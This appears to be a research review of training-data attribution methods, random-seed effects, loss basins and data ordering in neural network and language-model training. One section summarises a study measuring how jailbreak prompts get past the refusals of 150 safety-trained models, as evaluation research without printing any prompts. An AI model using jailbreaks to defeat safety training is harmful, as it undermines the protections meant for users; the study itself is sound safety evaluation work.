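Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE with six checkpoints and, in most cases, three segments, on models with up to 120 million weights. They removed random halves of the data, retrained from scratch, and averaged each result over 5 to 100 seeds. When every method used one training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions, TracIn and two other methods on every task. Averaging scores over ten trained models improved the competing methods considerably, and SOURCE lost its lead on CIFAR-10.

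SOURCE's advantage was clearest where influence functions should struggle. In one experiment, a network first learned to classify digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then trained only on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to predict how removing data from the first stage would affect the final model's performance on the 30-degree digits. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, so Bae and colleagues had to apply them to the combined data. SOURCE did better, and its scores from a single run usually beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs.

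This is good evidence that a score can trace effects back to an earlier stage of training. But the test averaged over seeds, and SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over a segment of training without using the exact step at which the network saw it. SOURCE therefore cannot identify a particular update that changed the course of one run.

MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, uses the exact steps of the training run. It starts with the gradient of the chosen behaviour at the final weights and works backwards through the recorded run. At each step, it computes how the behaviour would respond to a small change in the weight of each example in that batch, then updates the gradient to account for the step. An example's score is the sum of these responses across the run. To save memory, the method stores only a few states and recomputes the others. In practice, it takes about three to five times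 as much computation as training the model, and it must be repeated for each test question.

Ilyas and Engstrom checked MAGIC's scores by replaying training runs with a random 1% of the data removed. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model with two billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Part of this gap may arise because the older methods aim to predict an average over seeds rather than the result of a single run. MAGIC's accuracy declined as the share of data removed rose to 20%, as expected of a straight-line estimate.

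The language-model tests all started from pretrained models, so they covered only the influence of fine-tuning data. Where training from scratch is not smooth enough for MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. They acknowledge that this leaves the data from those steps without scores. This is a serious limitation for a study of path dependence, because a small change is most likely to matter early in training.

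Deng and colleagues measured how well their correction for AdamW works using a narrower replay test, in which one example is missing from one update. Under AdamW, removing an example changes both the size and the direction of later steps. The corrected method, AdamW-influence, carries this change forward along with the change in the weights.

For GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text, the correction raised the rank correlation between predicted and real effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at a step size of 0.00001, and from 0.37 to 0.73 at ten times that step size. For the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the corrected correlation was 0.67 at the smallest step size but only 0.28 at one twelve times larger. These correlations are over single examples, so they are not comparable with an LDS over groups.

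When few training steps remained, the corrected scores ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at every step size tested on the digit classifiers. When Deng and colleagues used the scores to choose training data, the best number of steps to look ahead was smaller at larger step sizes, falling from 25 at a step size of 0.0001 to 5 at 0.01.

Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates each score's error from the original run, without retraining. In their digit classifiers, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. An auditor with a full training record could use these estimates to identify scores that are likely to be wrong, though the formula was not tested on language models.

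### A language model learning arithmetic

Fine-tuning usually adjusts a model that already has most of its abilities. Lee and colleagues instead tested MAGIC on models that were acquiring a new skill. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, which came in four families:

- Worked examples set out a problem and its solution, step by step, in the format of the test.
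- Primitive facts gave single operations, such as 88 * 2 = 176.
- Verbal procedures described a calculation in English.
- Code traces wrote the calculation as lines of a program.

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 problems of the missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying by 3 to get 156. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them. The 152-million-weight model solved all 200 when it was a third of the way through its training.

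The low LDS values for the smaller model's whole run, 0.22 and 0.17, each come from only 12 removed subsets, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Even the top of that range is well below the scores MAGIC achieved in fine-tuning.

Lee and colleagues tried changing the training routine, but none of their settings allowed the model to learn while keeping the full-run scores stable. A small constant inside the optimiser can make the derivative better behaved, but at the larger values they tried, the model learned no arithmetic. The advice to modify training until it is smooth may therefore fail for the behaviour one wants to explain.

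For the more successful 100-step windows, Lee and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint on new data. They then repeated the continuation 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the new text blocks, and compared the results for eight test problems. The table gives the results for the larger model.

| Stage of learning | Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
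| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

Prediction was hardest just as the skill appeared, but this may not be a general pattern because all four windows came from one parent run. Accuracy changed by only a few problems within any window, and most of its rise happened outside the windows. The scores therefore explain a gradual fall in the loss, not the overall rise in accuracy.

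The successful windows in the larger model also used bigger batches than the original training runs, with 512 blocks of text per step instead of 64. In the smaller model, a window with 64 blocks per step had an LDS of 0.08. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Lee and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed in these comparisons, so smaller batches meant more steps, and they cannot tell which caused the decline. It is unclear how well MAGIC would work on even a short stretch of the original runs.

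The baseline multiplied gradients at the checkpoint that began each window. These first-order scores had LDS values between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same removals. The baseline rated arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, which looks sensible enough that a reader without the retraining results might have believed it. SOURCE would have been a stronger baseline, but it exceeded the computing budget.

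#### Examples and families of examples

An example that mattered in one run usually did not stand out in another. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser but scored the same blocks of text, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was at most 0.09. The most influential 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. In most such windows, the scores predicted replays of the same window well, so the disagreement probably reflects real differences between runs more than errors in the scores. A ranking of individual examples can therefore be accurate for the run it came from without helping to predict another run.

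The families were more consistent. As the skill appeared in the larger model, worked examples supplied 2.6 times their share of the most helpful 5% of blocks and 2.4 times their share of the most harmful 5%. Primitive facts showed a similar pattern, and web text was rare in both groups. This pattern recurred across seeds and settings, but it measures how strongly a family moves the loss in either direction, not whether the family is useful overall.

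To measure usefulness, Lee and colleagues removed whole families of blocks. They removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest eight times over, starting from the checkpoint where the larger model solved 17 problems. They repeated this with three seeds for each family and for a random selection of blocks.

| Data removed | Average number of problems solved, out of 200 | Share of the most helpful 5% of blocks, relative to share of the data |
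|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 | 2.64 |
| Primitive facts | 126 | 2.14 |
| Code traces | 139 | 1.39 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 | 1.21 |
| Web text | 163 | 0.16 |
| Random blocks | 148 | – |

Among the four arithmetic families, the order of usefulness matches the order of influence. Four items would match by chance one time in 24, so this is suggestive at most. For code traces and verbal procedures, the differences from random removal are also too small to be reliable with three seeds. Removing web text raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%, which alone could explain the improvement.

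The model solved no problems after training without worked examples, but these were the only family in the test's format, so it may have lost the ability to lay out an answer rather than the ability to calculate. Either way, it had solved 17 problems at the starting checkpoint, so early learning can be lost, in this case after eight passes through data without worked examples.

#### What the windows left out

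In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one 86-million-weight model on computer code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either. They then gave both models the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model that began with code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the one that began with web text solved 26.

Lee and colleagues list only one run for each model, so some of the gap could be due to chance. In later continuations with random data removed, the averages over two seeds per model were 160.5 and 129.5. Each continuation started from that model's own checkpoint shortly before the skill began to improve rapidly, so the comparison does not isolate the first phase. The smaller gap fits their interpretation that the first phase changed how quickly the models learned arithmetic.

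Attribution windows inside the arithmetic phase had almost perfect LDS values for both models (0.995 and 0.996). The scores could not explain why one model had learned so much faster than the other, because each window starts from a fixed checkpoint and leaves out the effects of earlier training. Removing code traces during the arithmetic phase did no more damage than removing random data, so someone who looked only at that phase might conclude that code had played no special part.

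The two models had different data in their first phase, so this is not path dependence in the strict sense. But a window would also miss an early event caused by the seed or the data order.

### How a near-perfect score can miss a decisive example

Longer windows would not fully solve the problem, because an LDS based on small random removals rarely tests any particular example. In Lee and colleagues' windows, each of the 48 retrainings omitted a random 1% of the blocks, so the probability that a given block was never omitted is 0.99⁴⁸, or about 62%. If that block had determined which rule the model learned, as the extra example did in the two-valley model, the test would probably have missed it.

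Suppose one of the 48 retrainings omitted the decisive block, and the model switched to a different rule. Suppose also that the scores ranked this removal in the middle, when its real effect was the largest, and ordered the other 47 perfectly. The rank correlation would still be about 0.97, so the LDS can be that high even when the scores completely fail to predict the effect of the one removal that mattered.

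Removing half the data, as Bae and colleagues did for SOURCE, tests every example many times. However, such a large change makes the linear approximation less reliable, and averaging over seeds hides what would have happened in any one run. Some researchers, including Bae and colleagues, also remove the examples with the highest scores and check whether the model's answer changes. This can reveal scores that are too high, but it misses any decisive example with a score near zero, because only high-scoring examples are removed.

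To test for early causes, researchers would have to pick out suspect examples some other way, replay the run from a point before those examples first appeared, and measure behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, where runs are most likely to differ. Deng and colleagues came closest by removing individual examples from individual updates, including early ones, but they measured only ordinary test loss.

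## Repeated training runs: what changes with the random seed and when the outcome is fixed

A retraining test compares models trained on different data. To judge how much of the difference the data caused, we need to know how much two runs on the same data would differ. To measure this, some researchers copy a network partway through training and check whether the copies still reach the same basin, which shows when the outcome became fixed. Others repeat whole runs with new seeds and look at which behaviours vary.

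### When a run settles into a basin

The copying experiments need a test for whether two finished networks lie in the same basin. The usual test blends their weights. If A and B stand for the two lists of weights, then αA + (1 − α)B is a network on the straight line between them, and α runs from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the furthest that the loss along this line rises above a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

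barrier = maximum over α of [L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B)]

In the two-valley example, the loss is 0 at the minima, +1 and −1, and 0.25 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 0.25. Two networks are in the same basin, in the strict sense, if the barrier between them is near zero, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line joining them. Curved low-loss paths seem to join most of the solutions that training finds, so a test that allowed curved paths would put nearly every network in one basin.

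Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced the copying design in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders and different random distortions of the images. They measured the barrier in classification error and treated anything under two percentage points as no barrier.

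When they made the copies before any training, every network except the smallest had a large barrier between its copies. Networks on the line between the copies did no better than guessing. But the barriers disappeared if the copies shared a short stretch of early training. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, 3% of training was enough for a ResNet-20 and 1.5% for a VGG-16. Two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, needed 20% and 16%.

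Copies made later also have less time to diverge, which could have produced this pattern by itself. Frankle and colleagues therefore gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run regardless of when they made them, and the results were the same. When they measured the barrier on training images instead of test images, however, it disappeared later for one of the ImageNet networks and never disappeared for the other in the range they examined.

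Reshuffling the data disturbs a run at every step, so this design cannot show how small a disturbance is enough. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, replaced the reshuffling with a single change:

1. Train a network for some number of steps and copy it.
2. Alter the weights of one copy slightly.
3. Train both copies to the end on identical batches in an identical order.
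4. Measure the barrier between them.

Kwok and colleagues found that altering one weight in a ResNet-20 at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same alterations had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point changes had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce any barrier. Larger batches, a slower initial rise in the step size, and wider, shallower networks all made runs more stable, but changes at the start still produced barriers under the most stable combination they tried.

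The researchers altered the network either in a random direction or in the direction of an extra training step on a random batch. At the start of training, both kinds of alteration produced high barriers. Early sensitivity therefore depends mainly on the state of the network, and much less on the kind of alteration.

Leaving one example out of the first few batches should have much the same effect as one of these alterations. Nearly every early example would then count as decisive, whatever it contained, because the run would have ended in a different basin without it. A correct answer to the replay question would therefore show that the run was unstable at that point, but would show very little about the example.

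The experiments also bear on the derivative-based methods. If the straight-line approximation behind these methods held for small disturbances, the distance between two runs would grow exponentially in an unstable stretch of training. Schioppa and colleagues saw such growth after resuming from a checkpoint, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially in their runs, and they do not identify the cause.

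Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones when trained on a new task. This may partly explain why MAGIC predicted the results of fine-tuning well but struggled with full runs from scratch. However, more pretraining did not always bring more stability. When the team fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the five language tasks. They saw a similar decline in stability when fine-tuning the language model OLMo on school mathematics problems. They suspect that long pretraining overfits the model to its original data and leaves it brittle.

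### Whether a different basin means different behaviour

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) proposes a link between barriers, which are a property of weights, and path dependence, which is about behaviour. In the paper, two networks count as using the same mechanism if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. For example, changing the background should not affect a network that recognises objects by shape, but it should affect one that relies on the background.

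"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" conjectures that if no straight low-loss line joins two networks, even after allowing for rearrangements of the weights that leave the outputs unchanged, the networks must use different mechanisms. The paper proves this only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and supports it with experiments on larger image classifiers. The converse has exceptions, since a low-loss line can sometimes join networks that use different mechanisms of similar complexity.

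In their main experiments, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to photographs, with its position indicating the correct label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on photographs without boxes. With small or moderate step sizes, the networks usually stayed connected to their starting point by a low-loss line and kept using the box. In one such case, when the researchers swapped the photograph but left the box in place, the network still gave the answer the box indicated 83% of the time. Larger steps produced a loss barrier between the networks and their starting point, and the networks' mechanism changed.

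These networks relied on the box because the researchers put it in the training data, so the experiments do not show that a new seed alone produces a new mechanism. The 100 copies of BERT are better evidence on that point, since they all had the same training data and the basin each copy ended up in matched how well it avoided the traps.

Whether a barrier remains between two trained networks can depend on which rearrangements of their weights are allowed. Kwok and colleagues found that swapping neurons, the best-known rearrangement, did not reduce the barriers they measured. They took this as a sign of real functional differences, but accepted that a better alignment method might change the result. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow many more rearrangements, such as rotating the coordinates in which the layers pass information to one another. In *Generalized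 Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), Theus, Cabodi and colleagues used this wider set to find straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models.

Li and Shen (2026) extended the approach in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* by adjusting both networks at once. The barriers nearly vanished for language models with 160 million weights and were small for models with billions. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, however, averaging the weights of separately pretrained models without any alignment gave results close to chance on benchmarks. Much of the barrier between two language models may therefore come from the arbitrary coordinates in which each model stores its weights.

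A low barrier also does not establish that two models behave alike. Li and Shen measured loss on ordinary Wikipedia text, and a disagreement about rare grammatical constructions would hardly affect that loss. Determining whether the seed changed a behaviour requires testing that behaviour in many runs.

### What stays the same across seeds

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia language models into a public collection of the same name. The collection has 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, each with 154 checkpoints. Runs of the same size differ only in their seeds.

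Most runs improved on benchmarks at similar times, and their internal representations of grammar and meaning stabilised at similar stages. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers, both among the ten largest models. In those two runs, the loss spiked during training and benchmark accuracy fell well below that of the other seeds.

But models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers across seeds using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when two models always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, just as the models began to give non-random answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 as they learned more, and stayed there. On a test with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same option on five questions out of eight.

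Another group used these runs to track how the contribution of each domain of the training data changed during training. Their paper, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), reports that the pattern was broadly the same in every seed they examined except one of the two outliers. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that families of examples had consistent influence across seeds, even though rankings of individual examples did not carry over.

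The loss varies even less, with a standard deviation across seeds of only about 0.008 in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Yet averaging the predictions of three models trained with different seeds gave a lower loss than the researchers projected for a single model of any size. Averaging would not have helped if the three models had made the same predictions, so they must have made different errors despite having almost the same loss.

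Varying only the starting weights or only the data order produced nearly the full spread in those models. If the two acted independently, their variances would add, and varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105 instead of the observed 0.0082. Five runs per condition give only rough estimates, but *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports the same pattern for image generators, using a standard score of image quality. Starting weights alone reproduced 67% of the full standard deviation, data order alone 51%, and the random noise used in this kind of training 77%. If these three sources were independent, their combined standard deviation would be 14% higher than the one observed. The perturbation experiments suggest that this happens because any early disturbance is enough to separate two runs, and a second adds little once they have separated.

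Benchmark accuracy is less stable across seeds than loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) using eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Loss on Wikipedia text and accuracy on one benchmark about everyday situations stayed fairly steady.

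The seed can even reverse the apparent effect of a change in the data. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the researchers first trained language models on artificial strings of brackets and then on ordinary text. Over three seeds, the bracket training raised average benchmark performance by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Its effect on a test of grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a study with only one seed could have reported that the bracket training either harmed or helped grammar.

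### Behaviour that splits into two groups

A small standard deviation can describe a tight cluster of runs, but averages are misleading when runs fall into separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups by training hundreds of small models. In one task, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the models trained with some seeds solved most of the longer problems and those trained with other seeds solved few, with not many in between.

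As the models grew, the share of successful seeds rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump if one run failed and the run at the next size succeeded. Zhao and colleagues argue that this explains some of the "emergent" abilities that seem to appear abruptly in larger models.

Scoring an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure can also create two groups out of small differences. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by replacing accuracy with the loss on the worst-predicted digit, which varies smoothly, and still found two groups.

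They found the same split in pretrained language models. Retraining a large model 80 times was too expensive, so they took a Qwen model with half a billion weights, replaced part of its last layers with random numbers, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this with 80 different sets of random numbers for each mixture:

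| Share of MMLU questions in the data | Accuracy on MMLU across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | Around or above 25% in every run |

Random guessing among valid answers scores 25%, so the group scoring near zero had not learned to answer in the required format. At the 10% mixture, loss on the test questions also formed separate groups, while training loss formed a single smooth cluster.

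These results are compatible with the consistency across seeds that PolyPythias reports. Average loss covers a great many ordinary predictions, and the training data determines most of them in the same way whatever path training takes. Differences between runs on a few kinds of input barely change the average, and differences in opposite directions cancel. Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs can vary more between runs, because several rules may fit the training data equally well and a run can learn any of them.

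The seed's effect also depends on how close the model is to a threshold. If a fraction p of seeds learns a rule that gives 100% accuracy and the rest score 0%, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds is 100 × √(p(1 − p)) percentage points. This is 50 points at p = 0.5, 22 at p = 0.95, and zero when all seeds succeed or all fail. The same behaviour can therefore look strongly path-dependent at one model size or data mixture and entirely reliable at another.

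Using a larger model does not always remove the split between runs. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights reached about 25% in every run on the mixture that had divided the smaller model's runs. But in the question-forming task from the start of this report, three-layer models clustered around 70% on unfamiliar questions, while six-layer models split between nearly 100% and nearly 0%. The extra capacity let them apply a rule consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied.

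### Differences that appear only after further training

Some effects of the seed appear only after the model is trained on a new task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two cities are. Each city was identified only by a code, so the models had to infer the cities' locations from the statements.

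They then fine-tuned every model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test questions mixed cities from both groups. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%.

Neither of the usual checks, pretraining loss and accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind, would have identified the models that did well on mixed questions. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that did best on the mixed questions. The typical model scored 89% on new questions of the familiar kind, and models that failed on mixed questions did about as well on the familiar kind as models that succeeded. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining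 seed, except for models of middling quality.

Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps. They trained two poor models to match the internal activity of a good one on ordinary pretraining text, and continued this during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. When they trained the poor models to match the good model's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 7%, even though the models' next-token predictions then matched more closely. Examining only the fine-tuning data would not reveal this cause, just as Lee and colleagues' arithmetic windows did not reveal the benefit of earlier training on code.

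Yang and Park also took ten runs and recombined their starting weights and data orders. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with another data order, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights. A run's success therefore depended on the combination of the two, so it makes little sense to credit either one alone.

### Models with the same training and different weaknesses

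Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. Evaluators usually test one finished model and treat its weaknesses as products of its training data and safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a second training run on the same data would produce a model with the same weaknesses.

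Chang and colleagues started from 75 public models with one billion weights each, one for each combination of 25 pretraining datasets and three seeds. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. They then sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and used another model to classify each answer as a refusal or not. A model's profile is the list of how often each prompt succeeded. They correlated the profiles of pairs of models and corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

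| What the two models have in common | Correlation, all 25 datasets | Correlation, main dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| The same data and seed, but separate pretraining runs | – | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Different data | 0.779 | – |

Models from the same pretraining run, which Chang and colleagues call twins, shared nearly all their weaknesses. Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The ordering held for all 25 datasets, and twins were also more alike than other pairs at 150 and 300 million weights. The researchers correctly matched each of 75 models to its twin from its profile alone. The judge made mistakes, but the gap between twins and other pairs also appeared when two of the researchers labelled a sample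 of answers by hand.

Data mattered more for how often a model gave way. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in models' average rates, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety training for 19%. As with loss, the average depends largely on the data, and the details depend more on the run.

The most surprising result, in the second row of the table, is that repeating a run with the same starting weights and data order produced models only slightly more like the original, or like each other, than models from different seeds. Chang and colleagues repeated one of the public runs this way twice, on their own hardware. They also trained one model that shared only its starting weights with the original and another that shared only its data order. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared either factor alone and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

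Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, so rounding can differ in the last digit from one run to the next. The perturbation experiments suggest that a difference this small can separate two runs if it occurs early enough. Sharing only the starting weights would then have no detectable effect, because the different data order separates the runs almost at once, and sharing only the data order would fail because the starting weights differ. Even when runs share both, rounding can still separate them. The reruns covered one dataset and very few pretraining runs, so the exact figures could change with more datasets and runs.

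Answering the replay question exactly therefore requires the original weights, the original data order, and hardware that reproduces every rounding error. This is possible. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained most of its models on a system that repeats calculations bit for bit. Without such a system, an auditor who leaves out one example and gets a different model cannot tell whether the example or the rounding caused the difference, unless repeated replays with the example left in come out alike.

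*The FID Lottery* describes 24 image generators trained with identical starting weights, data order and noise, so only rounding varied. It concludes that rounding does not drive the spread in image quality. The image-quality score summarises a whole collection of images, while Chang and colleagues compared models prompt by prompt. Rounding may change many details without changing an average much.

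### What repeated runs cannot show

Changing the seed usually changes several things at once. In PolyPythias, it changes both the starting weights and how documents are packed into training sequences, so runs with different seeds train on different sequences, not just the same sequences in a different order. Experiments that separate these factors can measure how much the outcome varies with each, but they don't identify the event that determined a particular run's outcome. To find that event, researchers have to copy the run at different points, as Frankle and Kwok did, and test the behaviour in question as well as the barrier.

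The number of training runs in a study limits which outcomes it can rule out. If an outcome appears in none of ten seeds, its true frequency could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With three seeds, it could be as high as 63%. Yang and Park did 278 runs, enough to rule out any unseen outcome more common than about 1%, but their models were tiny. Chang and colleagues stopped at one billion weights because of the cost, and cite a set of ten runs at seven billion that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each. Zhao and colleagues avoided this cost by randomising only the last layers of a pretrained model. This keeps most of what the original run had learned, so it cannot show how different a full rerun would be.

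An outcome that is rare across random seeds is not necessarily hard to produce on purpose. Someone who wants a model with an unusual behaviour can train with many seeds and keep the model that has it, without altering the data. Stability against random variation also offers limited protection against deliberate changes. Kwok and colleagues could still push networks into a new basin with larger alterations after reshuffling the data no longer did so.

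In an extreme case, Yang and Park pretrained some models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs produced good accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups, and supplying the missing relations after pretraining did not help in any of 25 further runs. But making the models imitate another model's internal map raised accuracy well above chance. That is a substantial intervention, and repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds would never have shown that it could work.

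Random shuffling similarly leaves some data orders untested. One hundred batches can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, almost all of which mix the data evenly. An order that puts every example of one kind first will almost never occur by chance, so even a very large seed study provides no evidence about its effect.

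## Ordering experiments: the same data in a different sequence

To learn what an unusual data order does, researchers have to create one by sorting a fixed set of training examples according to some rule, such as easy before hard. They then compare the resulting model with one trained on the same examples in random order.

### Why order changes the weights but not the score

Two training steps are enough to show why order matters. Suppose a network trains on batch 1 and then on batch 2. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights, and H₁ and H₂ their Hessians. The first step moves the weights by −η · g₁, which changes the gradient on the second batch to roughly g₂ − η · H₂g₁. The total movement for each order is therefore about

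1 then 2: −η · (g₁ + g₂) + η² · H₂g₁

2 then 1: −η · (g₁ + g₂) + η² · H₁g₂

Only the last term depends on the order. It is small because it contains the square of the step size. But a run has many thousands of steps, and early in training a tiny difference can send a network into another basin. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) argues that these terms mostly cancel when the program reshuffles the data on every pass and add up when it repeats the same order.

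The influence function has no term for the order of the training examples. Its Hessian is an average over the dataset, so for a given finished model, the scores would be the same whatever order it had seen the examples in. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that two identical copies of a text therefore get identical scores, even if the network saw one at the start of training and the other at the end.

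Order can still affect the scores indirectly, because a different order produces different final weights. This effect can be misleading, as the two-valley model shows. Suppose the extra example comes after step 100 instead of at the first step. By then w has reached −1. The example moves it to −0.8, and another 100 steps on the main loss bring it back to −1.

| When the extra example comes | Final w | Real change from removing it | Influence estimate, at full weight |
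|---|---|---|---|
| First step | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| After step 100, with 100 steps to follow | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The estimate changes with the order but is wrong in both orders. It is zero when the example determined the outcome and clearly non-zero when the example had no lasting effect.

Better estimation would not fix this. A more accurate inverse Hessian, or training that converges more fully, brings a computed score closer to the exact influence function. But the exact function also gives both copies of a text the same score, because its inputs don't include when the network saw each copy. This doesn't matter when the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, since every order then produces the same parameters.

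### Scoring an example by the step that used it

Wang and colleagues instead ask how the finished model would differ if one example were left out of one particular training step and everything else stayed the same. This is the replay question for a single appearance of an example, so the answer can differ between two copies of the same text.

The method estimates the answer with unrolled differentiation, which multiplies the example's gradient by a factor (I − ηH) for every later step. The resulting vector is called the example's data value embedding. Its dot product with the gradient of a test question estimates the example's effect on that question, so the most compute-intensive part of the calculation doesn't have to be repeated for each new question.

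Computing a Hessian at every step would cost too much, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a matrix built from the gradients of the examples in the batch. The embedding e(z) of an example z then becomes

e(z) = η · g(z) − η · Σ [g(z′) · g(z)] · e(z′)

Here g(z) is the example's gradient at the step that used it, and the sum runs over every example z′ that came later. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. Each later example reduces the influence of z to the extent that its gradient is similar to z's. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an early text about quantum computing, which keeps its influence if the topic stays rare but loses it if many similar texts follow.

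They tested the method on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, retraining it with single examples left out and the batch order unchanged. The estimates correlated strongly with the real effects, while influence scores hardly did. The influence function also gave the same score whether the example was missing from the last of three passes through the data or from all three.

#### Which periods of training matter most

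Wang and colleagues then scored training batches by their influence on the final model, using a Pythia model with 410 million weights trained on 1% of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Influence was very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. Biderman and colleagues' remark that late data has more influence therefore fits most of this run, but not its beginning.

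Wang and colleagues' explanation is that gradients are large at the start and shrink quickly, so later training does little to cancel the first large movements. In the middle of training, gradients are more even in size, and an earlier batch is followed by a larger amount of similar data, which makes it redundant.

An intervention by Wang and colleagues supports this picture. They used a compute-intensive procedure that picks better training batches during training. Using it only at the start and in the later part of the run, for less than half of training in total, worked about as well as using it throughout. Using it only in the first 4% gave about half the full benefit.

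The shape of the curve is more reliable than its height. Wang and colleagues divided each batch's score by the step size, and language-model training usually begins with very small steps, so the first batches have a smaller effect than the curve suggests. They also treated the optimiser as plain gradient descent, the mismatch that caused much of the error in Deng and colleagues' tests. The matrix that replaces the Hessian never has negative curvature, so at ordinary step sizes the method can shrink or preserve an early change but cannot reproduce the growth that carried the two-valley model away from its hilltop. It may therefore underestimate the influence of the early examples that determined which way a run went.

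A smaller experiment shows how much timing can matter for a single text. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three passes and looked for the training passages that most influenced a passage about a military video game, which was itself in the training data. After the first pass, a passage about the history of war ranked above the game passage's own copy, because the copy had appeared during the low-influence stretch of training. After the second and third passes, the copy ranked first.

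### What happens when the data is sorted

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) changed only the order of the data. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens, cut into the same blocks each time. They compared a random order with three that sorted the blocks by the age at which people typically learn their words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of their verbs.

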